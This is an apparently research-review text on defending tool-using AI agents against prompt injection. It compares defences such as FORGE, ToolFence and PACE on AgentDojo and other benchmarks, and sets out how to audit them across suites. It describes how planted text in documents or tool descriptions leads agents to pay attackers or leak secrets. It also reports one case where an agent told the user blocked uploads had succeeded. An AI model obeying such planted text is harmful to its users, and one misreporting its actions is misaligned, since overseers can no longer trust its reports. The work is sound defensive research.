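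Model rankings change less from one suite to another than between attacks through tool outputs and attacks through tool descriptions. A count from Sakib and colleagues' full results shows that, for attacks through tool outputs, 9 to 22 of the 78 pairs of models reverse order between suites, excluding ties. The number depends on which two suites are compared. Some rates for the Slack suite are based on only 25 cases, so small differences between models may be due to chance.

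A few reversals are too large to dismiss that way. In Banking, Qwen3.5-Flash looked slightly safer than Ministral-3B, with an ASR of 28.5% against 35.6%. In Slack, Qwen3.5-Flash's ASR was 80.0%, while Ministral-3B's was 8.0%. Ministral-3B is a very small model, so it may have been unable to carry out the Slack attacks. A company choosing between the two on their Banking scores would still have picked the model that was far easier to attack in Slack.

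The ranking of the suites also depends on the attack surface. Averaged over the 13 models, Slack had by far the highest ASR for tool outputs, at 58.2%, but its ASR for descriptions was 35.7%, slightly below Banking and Travel. Workspace had the lowest ASR on both surfaces, at 10.2% for outputs and 14.4% for descriptions.

One pattern did carry over fairly well. Sakib and colleagues used three suites to predict whether a model would be more vulnerable through outputs or descriptions in the fourth. They were right 76.9% of the time, with a 95% interval from 59.6% to 92.3%. Results from familiar suites can help a tester decide where to look for weaknesses in a new one, but they can't replace testing it.

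Defences can also protect one surface but not the other. Sakib and colleagues tested three of AgentDojo's defences on the banking suite, using three models.

| Defence | ASR, tool outputs (%) | ASR, tool descriptions (%) | Utility, no attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.1 | 51.1 | 64.6 |
| Repeating the user's request | 10.4 | 54.6 | 72.9 |
| Spotlighting | 17.4 | 53.9 | 68.8 |
| Tool filter | 0.0 | 0.0 | 27.1 |

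Repeating the user's request reduced attacks through tool outputs by more than 40% but gave no protection against attacks through tool descriptions. Spotlighting hardly helped with either. The tool filter stopped every attack of both kinds because it withholds tools and their descriptions from the agent, but this meant the agent completed less than half as many tasks.

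## What lets a defence handle a tool its authors never saw?

A rule that names `send_money` doesn't cover a payment tool with another name. A rule for every tool that moves money would cover both, but only if the defence can identify the new tool as one that moves money. Dropout, which trains a detector to work without a tool's name, can't provide the information needed to do that.

Several newer defences keep their rules separate from their descriptions of individual tools. The rules refer to what a tool does, what the user asked for or where a value came from, so they can stay the same when the tools change. A person or a model still has to write a description that connects each new tool to the rules, and a mistake in it can let attacks through or block legitimate actions.

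### Rules about what tools do

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) presents FORGE, a monitor that checks each tool call before it runs. Its rules are written in Datalog, a logic language originally developed for querying databases. One of the rules guards against data theft.

```
Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).
```

The rule blocks any action that sends data outside and depends on both untrusted text and secret data. FORGE checks for this dependence using a graph that links each message, call and result to the later ones it may have influenced. Suppose text planted in a supplier's document leads the agent to open a confidential file and email it to a stranger. The graph links both the document and the file to the email, so FORGE blocks the email. The same rule would block a chat message or a file upload, as long as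 FORGE can tell that the tool used sends data outside.

Whoever runs the system has to supply that fact. Datalog treats any fact it can't derive as false, so a new messaging tool without a label counts as one that doesn't send data outside, and the rule never applies to it. If no other rule allows or denies the call, FORGE uses the developer's default. The developer still has to choose between default-deny and default-allow, but for missing labels rather than missing names.

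In one case study, FORGE stops a coding agent from publishing code until security scanners have checked every edit. Palumbo and colleagues say that moving this policy to another coding program would mean listing that program's tools that edit code or push it to a shared repository, but the logic would stay the same. If the developer forgot to list an editing tool, the agent could publish that tool's edits unchecked, and if they forgot a push tool, it could skip the scanners altogether, in both cases without an error message.

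### Three defences on AgentDojo

For AgentDojo, Palumbo and colleagues wrote a policy based on the provenance of individual arguments. It checks whether the user requested this kind of effect, such as a deletion or a cancellation, and whether the destination or target came from the user or a trusted record. The person running the system assigns each consequential tool its kind of effect. If untrusted text may have influenced a call and the agent leaves the tool's destination field empty, the policy denies the call. This guards against a problem like the one in NOMOS, where a rule passed a call because it found no argument to check, but it works only if someone has marked which field holds the destination.

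They compared this policy with AgentDojo's tool filter and the main FIDES policy, which forbids consequential calls once the agent has read untrusted text. The agent was GPT-4o, and every run in this table also repeated the user's request after each batch of tool results.

| Defence added | Utility, no attack (%) | Utility, under attack (%) | ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7 | 72.5 | 14.1 |
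| Tool filter | 73.4 | 69.5 | 3.1 |
| FIDES policy | 33.2 | 34.4 | 0.6 |
| Provenance policy | 62.5 | 63.8 | 0.9 |

Checking arguments let the agent complete nearly twice as many tasks as the FIDES policy did, at about the same attack success rate. The comparison is somewhat unfair to FIDES as a whole because the test used AgentDojo's standard agent, whereas the full FIDES system hides untrusted text in variables so that the agent's context stays trusted for longer.

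The tool filter needs no labels, and it preserved more utility than either policy. On these suites, labelling tools and arguments reduced the ASR by about two points more than the filter did, but it also reduced utility without an attack by 11 points more. The filter's advantage probably depends on AgentDojo's predictable tasks, since the filter completed very few tasks on AgentDyn. Palumbo and colleagues didn't test FORGE on AgentDyn. They also pooled the four AgentDojo suites, so their results don't show whether the provenance policy worked equally well in each.

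Correct labels did not stop every attack either. In three runs without the repeated request, an attack led the agent to book an expensive hotel. The policy allowed the booking because the user had asked for a hotel on those dates and the hotel was in a trusted catalogue. No rule covered the user's price limit or preference for a high rating. A general category such as "creates a booking" left out these details.

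### ToolFence lets a model label the tools

In *ToolFence*, Li, Cao and Xiao (2026) use a language model to label tools. Before the agent starts, the model reads a developer-controlled copy of each tool's description and argument list. It labels the tool's effect, such as reading, communication, payment or deletion, and marks which arguments are sensitive. It is instructed to consider the whole description rather than guess the risk from fragments of a name.

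A second model call reads the user's request and these labels, but no outside text, and writes permissions for the task. For a request to pay BillPay $100, the permission would look roughly like this.

```
tool:       send_money
effect:     payment
recipient:  "BillPay", from the user's request
amount:     100, from the user's request
uses:       1
```

Ordinary software then checks every call the agent proposes. The tool must match a permission, each sensitive value must match the permitted value or come from the permitted source, and the permission must have uses left. The agent can choose the other arguments freely. A permission can allow a value to come from a tool's output, so the recipient of a bill payment could come from the file the user named. NOMOS would block that payment. ToolFence's check on the source could allow it, but could also pass an account number that an attacker planted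 in the same file.

If the agent needs a tool it doesn't have permission to use, another isolated model decides whether the user's request justifies granting permission. If that model approves, the software adds the permission and checks the call when the agent proposes it again. The agent can therefore use a new tool after a delay, which a fixed list would not allow.

On AgentDojo, ToolFence reduced the ASR for Qwen3-max from 21.2% to zero. Utility fell from 66.3% to 64.3% without an attack and rose from 55.2% to 62.1% under attack. The ASR was also zero for the other three models. The tests appear to omit 20 of the 629 original attack cases, all in Travel, that involve no harmful tool call. After Palumbo and colleagues excluded attempts that FORGE had blocked, all the remaining successes against its provenance policy in the table above were attacks of this kind.

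ToolFence was less effective against longer attacks. On AgentLAB, a benchmark that spreads an attack over several records in a long task, ToolFence reduced the attack success rate for Qwen3-max from 76.3% to 29.4%. Li, Cao and Xiao say an attacker can make a harmful step look like a necessary part of the work, and the reviewing model may then grant too broad a permission.

Tests with parts of ToolFence switched off show what the labels contribute. With Llama 3.3 70B on Agent Security Bench, removing the checks on sensitive arguments raised the attack success rate from 5.1% to 24.0%. Removing the review of missing permissions left that rate almost unchanged at 4.8%, but utility under attack fell from 44.3% to 35.8%. Bhagwatkar and colleagues' criticisms of the benchmark make the exact rates uncertain, but the two removals clearly had different effects.

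Security therefore depends heavily on whether the first model labels the arguments correctly. If it fails to mark a payment tool's `beneficiary` as sensitive, the software will let the agent put any account there. If it wrongly marks a calendar event's title as sensitive, the agent may be unable to choose a title. A model that reads descriptions should still catch sensitive arguments more often than Agent-Sentry's fixed list of names. Li, Cao and Xiao don't report how often their model mislabels a tool, which a developer would most need to know when adding one.

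### How specific a permission has to be

ToolFence's permissions are closer to least privilege than the tool filter's because they also restrict values, steps and the number of uses.

Li, Cao and Xiao tested four versions of tool permissions on proposed calls from AgentDojo's banking suite. Permissions that named only the tool accepted 89.3% of the unauthorised calls. Adding the source of each value lowered this to 84.5%, adding the stage of the task lowered it to 45.2%, and limiting the number of uses lowered it to 6.0%. All four versions accepted every legitimate call.

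The two large drops warrant some caution because the researchers deliberately added repeated calls and calls at the wrong stage to the test, and a different mix would have given different percentages. The remaining errors all came from one task in which the user's own request contained the attacker's account number, so no provenance check could catch them.

A model can also write permissions that are too strict, and its developers may not notice. Palumbo and colleagues had a model write five Datalog versions of an airline's written customer-service policy. They revised each version until it agreed with a model judge on every decision in a set of recorded runs. In 15 trials on new tasks, two versions succeeded every time, but the worst succeeded only 10 times.

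Most of the failures came from blocked cancellations. The airline's policy requires an approved reason only when a customer relies on travel insurance, but the faulty rules required one for every cancellation. In the recorded runs, the agent had tried to cancel three times and the judge had called each attempt a violation, so a rule that refused every cancellation would have matched those runs perfectly.

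The problem is worse for a newly connected tool, which may have no recorded runs. Before relying on rules that a model has written for the tool, a developer would need examples of calls the rules should allow and calls they should refuse.

### PACE checks effects against the request

*PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes another system that decides whether to allow each tool call just before it runs. Every tool needs a schema that declares its effects as well as its arguments. PACE refuses a call if the tool or any of its arguments has no schema.

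For other calls, PACE works in four phases. It first freezes the proposed arguments so they can't change after the check. It then traces where each value came from and uses the schema to list the call's effects, such as which account a payment would change and whether the change is permanent.

In the next phase, PACE makes two separate checks. The path check looks for a route from untrusted or secret data to a harmful effect, and a way to cut it, usually by blocking the call. The effect check compares every effect with permissions derived from the user's request, including limits on the target, the arguments and the number of uses. PACE then blocks, changes or runs the call, and records the result so that it can trace any values the agent uses later.

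Li, Wang and colleagues proved guarantees for a strict version of their defence but tested a looser one. The looser version can run a tool call that the path check blocked if the effect check approves it. It can also run a low-impact call that the user hasn't authorised. A call counts as low-impact if the schema describes all its effects as reversible, with no outside destination and no lasting side effects.

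PACE therefore relies heavily on the person who writes a tool's schema. If they mistakenly describe a new messaging tool as low-impact, PACE could let it send data without the user's authorisation. PACE rechecks its decisions with a separate program, but that program reads the same schemas, so it would repeat the mistake.

### PACE on eight benchmarks

The tests covered eight benchmarks and three models. The table shows the ASR without a defence and with PACE, in each case for the type of attack or group of tasks with the highest rate. (The InjecAgent row leaves out a second-stage rate that applies only to some runs.)

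| Benchmark | Qwen-3.8-27B (%) | DeepSeek-V4-Flash (%) | GPT-5.6 Luna (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 48.0 → 0.0 | 99.8 → 5.1 | 100.0 → 8.1 |
| AgentDyn | 32.5 → 0.0 | 19.5 → 0.1 | 19.5 → 0.0 |
| Agent Security Bench | 88.5 → 0.4 | 74.1 → 10.5 | 81.1 → 8.8 |
| WASP (web tasks) | 19.0 → 7.1 | 9.5 → 0.0 | 4.8 → 0.0 |
| InjecAgent | 23.7 → 0.0 | 28.1 → 3.1 | 18.6 → 2.4 |
| PASB (personal assistants) | 85.0 → 0.0 | 92.5 → 5.0 | 97.5 → 2.5 |
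| MCPTox (tool descriptions) | 32.5 → 0.0 | 56.5 → 2.6 | 86.9 → 2.7 |
| MSB (MCP tools) | 38.8 → 2.5 | 100.0 → 3.8 | 98.8 → 3.8 |

PACE had the lowest attack success rate in 62 of 79 comparisons with other defences and tied for lowest in 14. On the full benchmarks, it lowered utility by less than three points. On AgentDyn, where CaMeL completed no tasks with Qwen, PACE scored 60.5% for utility, compared with 63.4% for the undefended agent.

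Li, Wang and colleagues knew the tools in advance. They prepared policies and schemas for each benchmark, using its public tool interfaces, its task formats and some development tests, and stopped changing them before the final runs. The results, which would be excellent for unfamiliar tools, are evidence that one checking method can work in many settings once someone has described the tools carefully. They don't show how well the method would work with a hastily written schema, or how long a good one takes to write.

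The small loss of utility on AgentDyn is also uncertain. In a separate test of PACE's parts on 60 AgentDyn cases, the complete system cut Qwen's utility from 66.7% to 33.3%. Li, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the three-point limit doesn't hold for this smaller set, which they say has a different mix of tasks. The path check alone stopped every attack but also every user task, while the effect check alone let 1.7% of attacks succeed and had a utility of 36.7%.

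Some of the rival defences were at a disadvantage because Li, Wang and colleagues tested them in adapted form. CaMeL, FIDES and DRIFT ran in their original form only on AgentDojo and were adapted for the other benchmarks they were tested on. Progent and the tool filter were adapted for some benchmarks but not others. The prompting defences all ran in their original form. On WASP, the adapted FIDES completed no user tasks with Qwen, which may reflect a poor fit with the benchmark more than a weakness in the defence's policy.

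Even the AgentDojo figures are hard to reconcile with other studies. In the PACE tests, attacks on CaMeL succeeded up to 28.1% of the time with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 36.1% with GPT-5.6 Luna. Li, Cao and Xiao found that no attacks on CaMeL succeeded with any of their four models, and *AutoDojo* found a success rate of no more than 5.0% in any of three suites under the standard attack. With no defence, every attack in the PACE tests succeeded more than 97% of the time against DeepSeek-V4-Flash, but *AutoDojo* measured 17.9% for the same model in the Travel suite. The set-ups must have differed in some important way, so the size of PACE's improvement on AgentDojo needs confirmation.

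### When the user's request permits the attack

A permission derived from the request can stop an attack only if the attacker wants something the request doesn't cover. Li, Wang and colleagues checked this for all 629 original AgentDojo cases by comparing the attacker's intended calls with the permissions PACE would derive.

| Suite | Attack cases | Outside the user's permission | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
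| Banking | 144 | 60 | 41.7 |
| Slack | 105 | 39 | 37.1 |
| Travel | 140 | 93 | 66.4 |
| Workspace | 240 | 183 | 76.3 |
| All four | 629 | 375 | 59.6 |

In the other 254 cases, PACE has to rely on its remaining checks, such as whether an argument came from a suitable source. Slack and Banking have the largest shares of these harder cases, so a developer who tested this kind of permission mainly in Workspace would overestimate how well it works.

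The researchers also ran an adaptive attack that revised its text for up to 50 attempts per case. It succeeded in 21 of 30 cases against the undefended agent and in none against PACE. But all 30 were cases in which the user's permission didn't cover the attacker's goal, and none came from Banking. The test shows that rewording the attack didn't get past the authorisation check, but it leaves out the cases in which that check would have approved the attacker's action.

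### A tool that changes after approval

A correct label can also become wrong when the tool changes. Suppose a company approves a note-reading tool and labels it read-only, and the supplier later releases a version that also sends each note to an outside server. If the approval is tied to the tool's name, the approval and the label carry over to the new version. Every rule still treats the tool as read-only, and the list of labelled tools looks complete because no label is missing.

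ToolFence keeps its own copy of each tool's reviewed description, arguments and labels, so a supplier can't gain new permissions by editing the description that the agent reads. On MCPTox, where attackers plant text in tool descriptions, ToolFence lowered the attack success rate for Qwen3-max from 38.1% to 6.1%. But the stored copy doesn't include the tool's code. ToolFence also reuses approved permissions in later sessions, matching them by tool, effect and kinds of arguments. A tool with new code but the same name and arguments would still match.

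A stricter system could tie each approval to a fingerprint of the code, a short value that changes whenever the code does. Any update would suspend the approval until someone reviewed the new version. This would catch the changed note reader if it ran on the company's own computers. But it would interrupt work after every harmless update, and it wouldn't help with a tool on the supplier's server, where the company can't inspect the code.

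A tool can also be dangerous because of its written instructions rather than its code. Li, Wang and colleagues give the example of a skill, a reusable package of code and written instructions, for sending email. Its code sends whatever message the agent has composed. In a safe version, the instructions tell the agent to use a fixed template, while in a malicious version they tell it to include a password. Both versions have the same code, so a defence that checks only the code's fingerprint would accept both.

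They prove more generally that if a reviewer's evidence looks the same for a safe package and a leaking one, no reliable approval process based on that evidence can exempt either package from runtime checks. Including the instructions in the fingerprint would show that they had changed, but someone would still have to judge whether the new instructions were safe.

PACE therefore checks every call, even if someone has carefully reviewed the tool. It also cancels a decision if the registered schemas or permissions change before the call runs. But it can detect only the effects that a schema declares. If the note reader sends data from inside its own code and its schema still describes it as read-only, PACE has no record of the transfer and can't block it.

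## How should a cross-suite audit be designed and read?

A test that relied on PACE's own schemas would miss the same undeclared transfers. An auditor testing whether a defence works with new tools therefore needs a separate record of what those tools can do, made before anyone runs the defence.

### The claim and the inventory

The auditor starts by writing down the claim the audit will test. The claim might be that, on suites its developers haven't seen, a defence with its current rules will stop at least 80% of the attacks that succeed without it, and will lower utility by no more than 10 percentage points when there is no attack. Setting these limits first prevents anyone from later choosing limits that the defence happens to meet. The right limits depend on the agent's job. Letting through one in five of those attacks might be tolerable for an agent that drafts calendar events, but not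 for one that makes payments.

The auditor then lists every tool in the old and new suites and records whether the defence lists it, whether it is a source, a sink or both, which of its arguments the defence checks, and what happens to a call that no rule covers. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) has a simple inventory like this, with five reading tools as entry points for attacks and seven tools with side effects as the attacker's targets. Its web reader, `fetch_url`, appears only among the entry points, but a transfer audit should also list it as a sink.

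Arguments need their own column because a count of listed tools would not show that a defence ignores part of what a tool sends. Singh and Srinivasa (2026), in *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, tested a guard that checked where a coding agent's uploads were going but not what they contained. Planted text led the agent to upload a file containing a secret to an approved server, and the guard allowed it. The guard cut harmful runs from 7 in 14 to 2, and both remaining runs were leaks of this kind.

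### Coverage of all calls and of harmful calls

The auditor should compute each suite's tool coverage both over all calls, as Abbasi and colleagues do, and over only the calls that carry out an attacker's goal. For defences that label data, the auditor also needs the share of attacks that arrive through a labelled source.

The second figure helps to explain a leak. Suppose the invented defence from the pooling example, which let through 34 attacks in Slack, was written for Banking, but its list happens to include the tools for three of Slack's five attacker goals. The list then covers 63 of the 105 attack cases. If each attack needs one harmful call, the list covers 60% of harmful calls, even if it covers 90% of all calls.

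If all 34 successful attacks fall in the other 42 cases, missing entries are the likely cause, and adding the tools to the list may fix the problem. If the successes are spread over all five goals, some of the rules are failing on tools they do cover, so adding more tools won't help.

### Checking the test before the defence

The auditor should next run the agent without a defence and check that the test measures what it is supposed to. The planted text has to reach the agent, the checker has to detect successful attacks, and the simulated tools have to work as described. Recent studies found failures of all three kinds.

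*Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (Shaw, 2026) found that 39 of the 43 attacks in one benchmark had never reached the agent. The benchmark's software planted an attack only if the test case described the data source in one of four exact phrases. Otherwise, it gave no warning and still counted the run as an attack.

The software also counted an attack as successful whenever the agent used the tool the attacker wanted, whatever the arguments. If both the user and the attacker needed a database query, an agent that ignored the attacker and did its job would be counted as hijacked. When Shaw rescored 258 recorded attack runs, attacks appeared to succeed 21.7% of the time when judged by tool name but only 1.2% when judged by the arguments. In a transfer audit, this error could make a defence appear to fail in any suite where users and attackers need the same tools.

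The benchmark reported many wrongly refused actions even when no defence was running, an impossible result that was a warning sign. The actions had failed because of missing files and other faults in the simulated environment.

The auditor should also check that the model can use tools at all. Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, a small model, produced no valid tool calls on ten trivial tasks, so Shaw classed its security as unmeasurable, however low its attack success rate (ASR).

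Singh and Srinivasa had trouble with both delivery and scoring in a small test on AgentDojo's banking suite in November 2026. They used three user tasks, with and without planted text, and ran each version twice, which gave six attacked runs. The planted text reached the agent in only four of them, and in all four the agent sent money to the attacker. In the other two, the user had asked for a summary of spending, and the agent answered without calling any tool. Counting those two runs lowers the attack success rate from four out of four to four out of six, but they are not evidence that the agent can resist an attack.

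AgentDojo's checker for this attack also had a bug. The attacker wanted the agent to find the account number of someone the user had eaten pizza with and put it in the subject of a payment. The checker tested the subject with this condition.

```
recipient or "" in t.subject
```

Python treats this as two alternatives, and the first is true whenever `recipient` isn't empty, so any payment to the attacker passed the check, whatever its subject. The subjects contained other account numbers, including the user's own. The agent sent money to the attacker, but the test didn't show that it had leaked the number the attacker wanted. Singh and Srinivasa kept the checker's original count and reported the payments separately.

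*MetaPI* (2026), which describes a method for building injection benchmarks, has safeguards against both problems. It records an attack as "not delivered" if the agent never reaches the place where the injected text should appear. It also runs every task with the same defence but no attack, and excludes any attack whose success test already passes in that clean run. The clean run is also used to measure utility. An auditor should still count undelivered attacks separately for each suite, because a defence that blocks a reading tool also prevents delivery, and leaving those cases out would hide this form of over-blocking.

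A checker shouldn't rely on the defence's own log or on the agent's account of what it did. Singh and Srinivasa recorded what arrived at the receiving server. In one experiment, a rule blocked four uploads, and each time the agent told the user that the upload had succeeded. Their server check looked only for particular encodings of the secret, so it caught five encoded leaks but missed three that a later search found. Two of those three leaks occurred with the guard on, which raised its count of harmful runs from 2 in 6 to 4 in 6.

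### Tools that don't do what they promise

In *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?*, Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang (2026) checked the simulated tools themselves. They turned each tool's description into a contract, a list of conditions that software can test. They then ran the tool in a fresh environment and compared the environment before and after the call. For example, if a tool is described as changing a booking's end date, the stored end date has to change.

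An audit of four agent benchmarks, three with this method and one by hand, found at least one tool in each whose behaviour didn't match what the agent had been told. At least five of AgentDojo's 25 state-changing tools differ from their descriptions. The tool for inviting someone to Slack never uses the email address it is given. The tool for updating a scheduled payment can make the payment recurring but can't stop it from recurring, though it reports success either way. A cancelled calendar event still shows up in searches, contrary to the tool's description.

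Such faults matter most for defences that read tool descriptions. For example, ToolFence's labelling model could reasonably mark the email address in a Slack invitation as sensitive. That argument has no effect in AgentDojo, so checking it could block legitimate invitations without preventing any harm the benchmark can record.

The clearest case is MedAgentBench, a benchmark in which agents work with simulated health records. When an agent tries to change a record, the software replies that the request was "accepted and executed successfully", but no record changes. The MedAgentBench paper describes this simplification, but the agent isn't told. The grader treats the success message as evidence that the action worked, so the scores show whether the agent sent the expected request. A security test with the same design could report that an attacker had changed a record that was never altered.

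Bellibatlu and colleagues don't claim that these faults changed any particular published score. They replayed ten reference solutions from another benchmark, tau2-bench, and none triggered the faults they had found there. But their checker missed most of the faults they planted to test it, usually because no trial call exposed them. The five faulty AgentDojo tools are therefore a minimum, and a tool that passes such a check may still be faulty. It makes sense to begin a transfer audit with the tools that the attackers' goals require and to confirm by hand that each one changes the environment as described.

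### One test before the port and one after

The auditor should then freeze the defence by recording its exact rules, model, prompts and thresholds and changing none of them. The first test on the held-out suites uses this frozen version. It shows how the defence would perform on the day a company connected the new tools.

After that, someone ports the defence by writing the missing rules or labels, and the auditor repeats the test. The second result shows how well the defence works after adaptation. A large improvement means the design transfers but the released version doesn't. If the result barely changes, the problem probably lies in the design or the tasks.

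The auditor should log who ported the defence, how long it took, how often they revised the rules and what they could see. Someone who has studied the simulated accounts or the attackers' goals has an advantage that a customer wouldn't have, as with the hand-written Progent policies for AgentDyn. Ideally, the person porting the defence would see only the tool definitions and some ordinary example tasks, not the attacks. The time matters because a defence that needs a week of expert work for every new tool may be secure but impractical.

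Fixes made after the results are known should be tested and reported separately. Singh and Srinivasa wrote a rule that allowed only four exact messages to leave the agent's computer. It stopped both attacks they tried, but it also stopped both legitimate uploads, because the agent had typed a backslash and the letter n where the rule expected a line break. After they changed the rule to accept either form, both uploads went through and both attacks still failed. They reported these four runs as a new experiment and left the first result unchanged.

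The auditor has to ask what the developers had seen before they froze the defence, because freezing it doesn't make a suite held-out. Singh and Srinivasa froze all the files eight seconds before starting their main experiments, but they had already explored the tasks, and they say that the results are not a held-out test.

### Separating new names from new tasks

The AgentDyn results couldn't separate the effect of new tools from that of new tasks. An audit can do so with four conditions.

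| Condition | Tools | Tasks | Likely cause if the defence fails here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Listed | Familiar | The defence is weak even on its own suite |
| Renamed | The same tools with new names | Familiar | The defence depends on names |
| New tasks | Listed | New | The defence depends on the kind of request |
| Everything new | New | New | New functions or argument shapes, if the defence passed the other three |

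The auditor runs the agent with and without the defence in every condition, because a new tool name can change the agent's behaviour as well as the defence's. *Threat-Preserving Representation Sensitivity in Agent-Security Benchmarks* (2026) reports an experiment on Agent Security Bench that removed threatening words from the names of the attackers' tools. This change alone raised the attack success rate from 36.7% to 48.3% for GPT-5-mini and from 20.9% to 34.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Without an undefended run under the new names, an auditor might blame such a rise on the defence.

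A new name also has to describe what the tool does. In the same study, 30 of 32 tools were suitable for renaming, but only 10 of the new names passed a blind check for this. An auditor should have the new names checked by someone who hasn't seen the old ones.

It helps to change tool names and argument names separately. Rules like those in NOMOS could keep working after a tool is renamed, if someone updated the list, but still fail because `recipient` had become `recipients`. *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination Escape in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) has rules for changing a tool's name, description or argument names one at a time, and for changing all three together and reordering the arguments.

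An audit of guards based on language models also needs a control that changes only the formatting, because these guards can react to any change in their input. Demirkiran and Ernstberger, whose renaming test made Claude Haiku 4.5 block more safe steps, ran such a control by changing only the spaces and line breaks around the data. Haiku's blocking rate moved by 1.6 percentage points, far less than the 11.5 points it moved with the new names. The researchers also mixed the original and edited versions in one sequence of calls, so that a gradual change in the model's behaviour wouldn't look like an effect of the names.

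In the condition with new tasks, the auditor should recompute coverage, since new tasks sometimes use tools that the old ones didn't. The attackers' goals and the places where text is planted should stay the same, so that the condition isolates the effect of the tasks.

### Harmless tasks that need the missing tools

If no user task in the test requires an unlisted tool, a defence that refuses all unlisted tools will appear not to reduce the agent's usefulness. The test therefore needs harmless tasks that can't be done without those tools, and the auditor should confirm that the undefended agent can complete them.

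Utility depends heavily on how many of the harmless tasks need unlisted tools. Singh and Srinivasa tested a sandbox that cut off the agent's network access. In their first experiment, one of the four harmless tasks required an upload, and the agent completed 6 of 8 runs. In a larger experiment, six of the twelve harmless tasks required an upload, and the agent completed 12 of 24 runs. The agent failed every run that required an upload and no others, so utility fell from 75% to 50% only because the mix of tasks had changed. An auditor should report utility separately for tasks that need unlisted tools and for the rest.

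Recording each refusal is also worthwhile, because two defences with the same utility can behave differently. In another experiment by Singh and Srinivasa, each of the six setups, including the one with no defence, completed 2 of 6 harmless runs under the stricter of two scoring rules. Formatting mistakes caused many of the failures, but one setup refused two legitimate uploads, and another refused ten attempts to upload data or run a command.

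An audit should include attacks that adapt to the defence, because fixed attacks often make a defence look stronger than it is. *AutoDojo* found this across ten defences and six suites.

### Reading each suite separately

Suppose the invented Banking defence has now gone through the first test unedited. For each suite, the auditor divides the number of attacks that succeed with the defence by the number that succeed without it, which gives the share of attacks that survive. The utility figures below are also invented.

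| Suite | Attacks surviving | Share (%) | User tasks completed, no attack: undefended → defended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 0 of 86 | 0.0 | 13 → 13 of 16 |
| Slack | 34 of 80 | 42.5 | 17 → 16 of 21 |
| Travel | 30 of 75 | 40.0 | 13 → 4 of 20 |
| Workspace | 6 of 56 | 10.7 | 30 → 29 of 40 |

The surviving shares in Travel and Slack are almost equal, so most of the difference in ASR with the defence on (21.4% in Travel, 32.4% in Slack) existed before the defence was added. The loss of utility differs much more. In Slack the agent still does nearly all its work, while in Travel it has lost nine of the 13 tasks it could do before. Some attacks in Travel may have failed only because the agent stopped early, so Travel's surviving share of 40% could understate how many would get through if the over-blocking were fixed. The record of refusals would show whether the defence had refused the attacker's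 call or an earlier, legitimate one.

Dividing one total by the other is only an approximation, since an attack that failed without the defence may succeed with it. Following the 80 individual cases would be more exact, but an agent that obeys an attack once may ignore it the next time. Some of the 80 would therefore fail on a second attempt even without a defence, and running the undefended agent twice shows how many. Singh and Srinivasa warn that looking only at attacks that worked without a defence biases the comparison, while counting attacks that never worked as successful blocks exaggerates the protection. An auditor can avoid both errors by reporting the surviving share alongside the ASR for all planned cases.

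Runs without a result should also stay in the report. One guard that Singh and Srinivasa tested, SafeAgents, uses a language model as a judge, and the judge failed to return a result in 4 of 12 attacked runs. Harm occurred in 4 of the other 8. The number of harmful runs is therefore between 4 and 8 out of 12 (33% to 67%), depending on what would have happened in the missing runs. Dropping those runs would give a single figure of 50% and hide the range.

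### How much a zero can show

No attack succeeded in the 144 Banking cases, which limits how high the true success rate could plausibly be but doesn't prove that it is zero. If each attack independently succeeded with probability *p*, the chance of seeing no successes in *n* attacks would be (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance is 5%.

```
upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)
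```

The bound would be 2.1% if the 144 cases were independent. They aren't fully independent, because Debenedetti and colleagues made them by pairing nine attacker goals with 16 user tasks. A rule that blocks payments to strangers, for example, will probably block the same fraudulent payment in all 16 tasks. If every goal had the same result across all 16 tasks, the test would contain only nine independent cases, and the bound would be 28.3%.

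| Independent units with no successful attack | 95% upper bound (%) |
|---|---|
| 9 (Banking's attacker goals) | 28.3 |
| 14 | 19.3 |
| 35 (all AgentDojo goals in version 1.2.1) | 8.2 |
| 59 | 5.0 |
| 144 (Banking's attack cases) | 2.1 |

The right figure for Banking is probably between 2.1% and 28.3%. The 16 cases for each goal aren't exact copies, because a different user task changes what the agent is doing when it reads the planted text. An auditor should report both bounds unless the results show how similar the cases are. If the undefended agent obeys some goals in every task and others in none, the lower figure is hard to justify.

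Adding user tasks does little to tighten the upper bound on the attack success rate if the attacker goals are the independent units. Lowering that bound to 5% takes about 59 goals with no successful attack, and AgentDojo has only 35 across its four suites. An auditor who needs more certainty should therefore write new attacker goals first.

The same caution applies when some attacks succeed. If the 105 Slack cases were independent, 34 successes would give a 95% interval of roughly 24% to 42% for the ASR. If instead the defence fails on two of the five goals, the evidence is closer to two failures in five, and the interval runs from about 5% to 85%. For more complicated results, the auditor can estimate an interval by repeatedly drawing whole groups of related cases at random. Abbasi and colleagues did this with 117 groups of AgentDojo runs that shared a user task. The method is unreliable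 with few groups, such as Slack's five goals.

Different wordings of one attack shouldn't count as separate evidence either. *Render Before Reading* (2026) reports 910 attack trials for each combination of model and delivery method, from seven templates tried on each of 130 task-goal pairs. Its ASR is the share of the 130 pairs in which at least one template worked. Counting pairs keeps the repeated wordings from inflating the sample size, but the resulting rate will usually be higher than an average over single attempts, so the two shouldn't be compared directly.

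These bounds apply only to attacks like the ones in the test. AgentDojo uses a hand-picked set of attacker goals, and a real attacker may want something outside that set.

Small samples can also hide a difference between two defences. Shaw calculated that a test would need 62 attacks per defence to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in ASR from 60% to 35%, but the corrected benchmark has 43. Against GPT-5.6 Terra without a defence, one of the 43 attacks succeeded, so even a perfect defence could have prevented only one.

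### Reaching a verdict

The auditor should give each suite its own verdict, using the limits set at the start, but should first rule out a broken or uninformative test. If the planted text didn't arrive, or attacks rarely succeeded without the defence, a low ASR is not evidence that the defence works, and the verdict has to be "cannot tell". Utility may still be informative, because a defence can over-block in a suite where no attack works.

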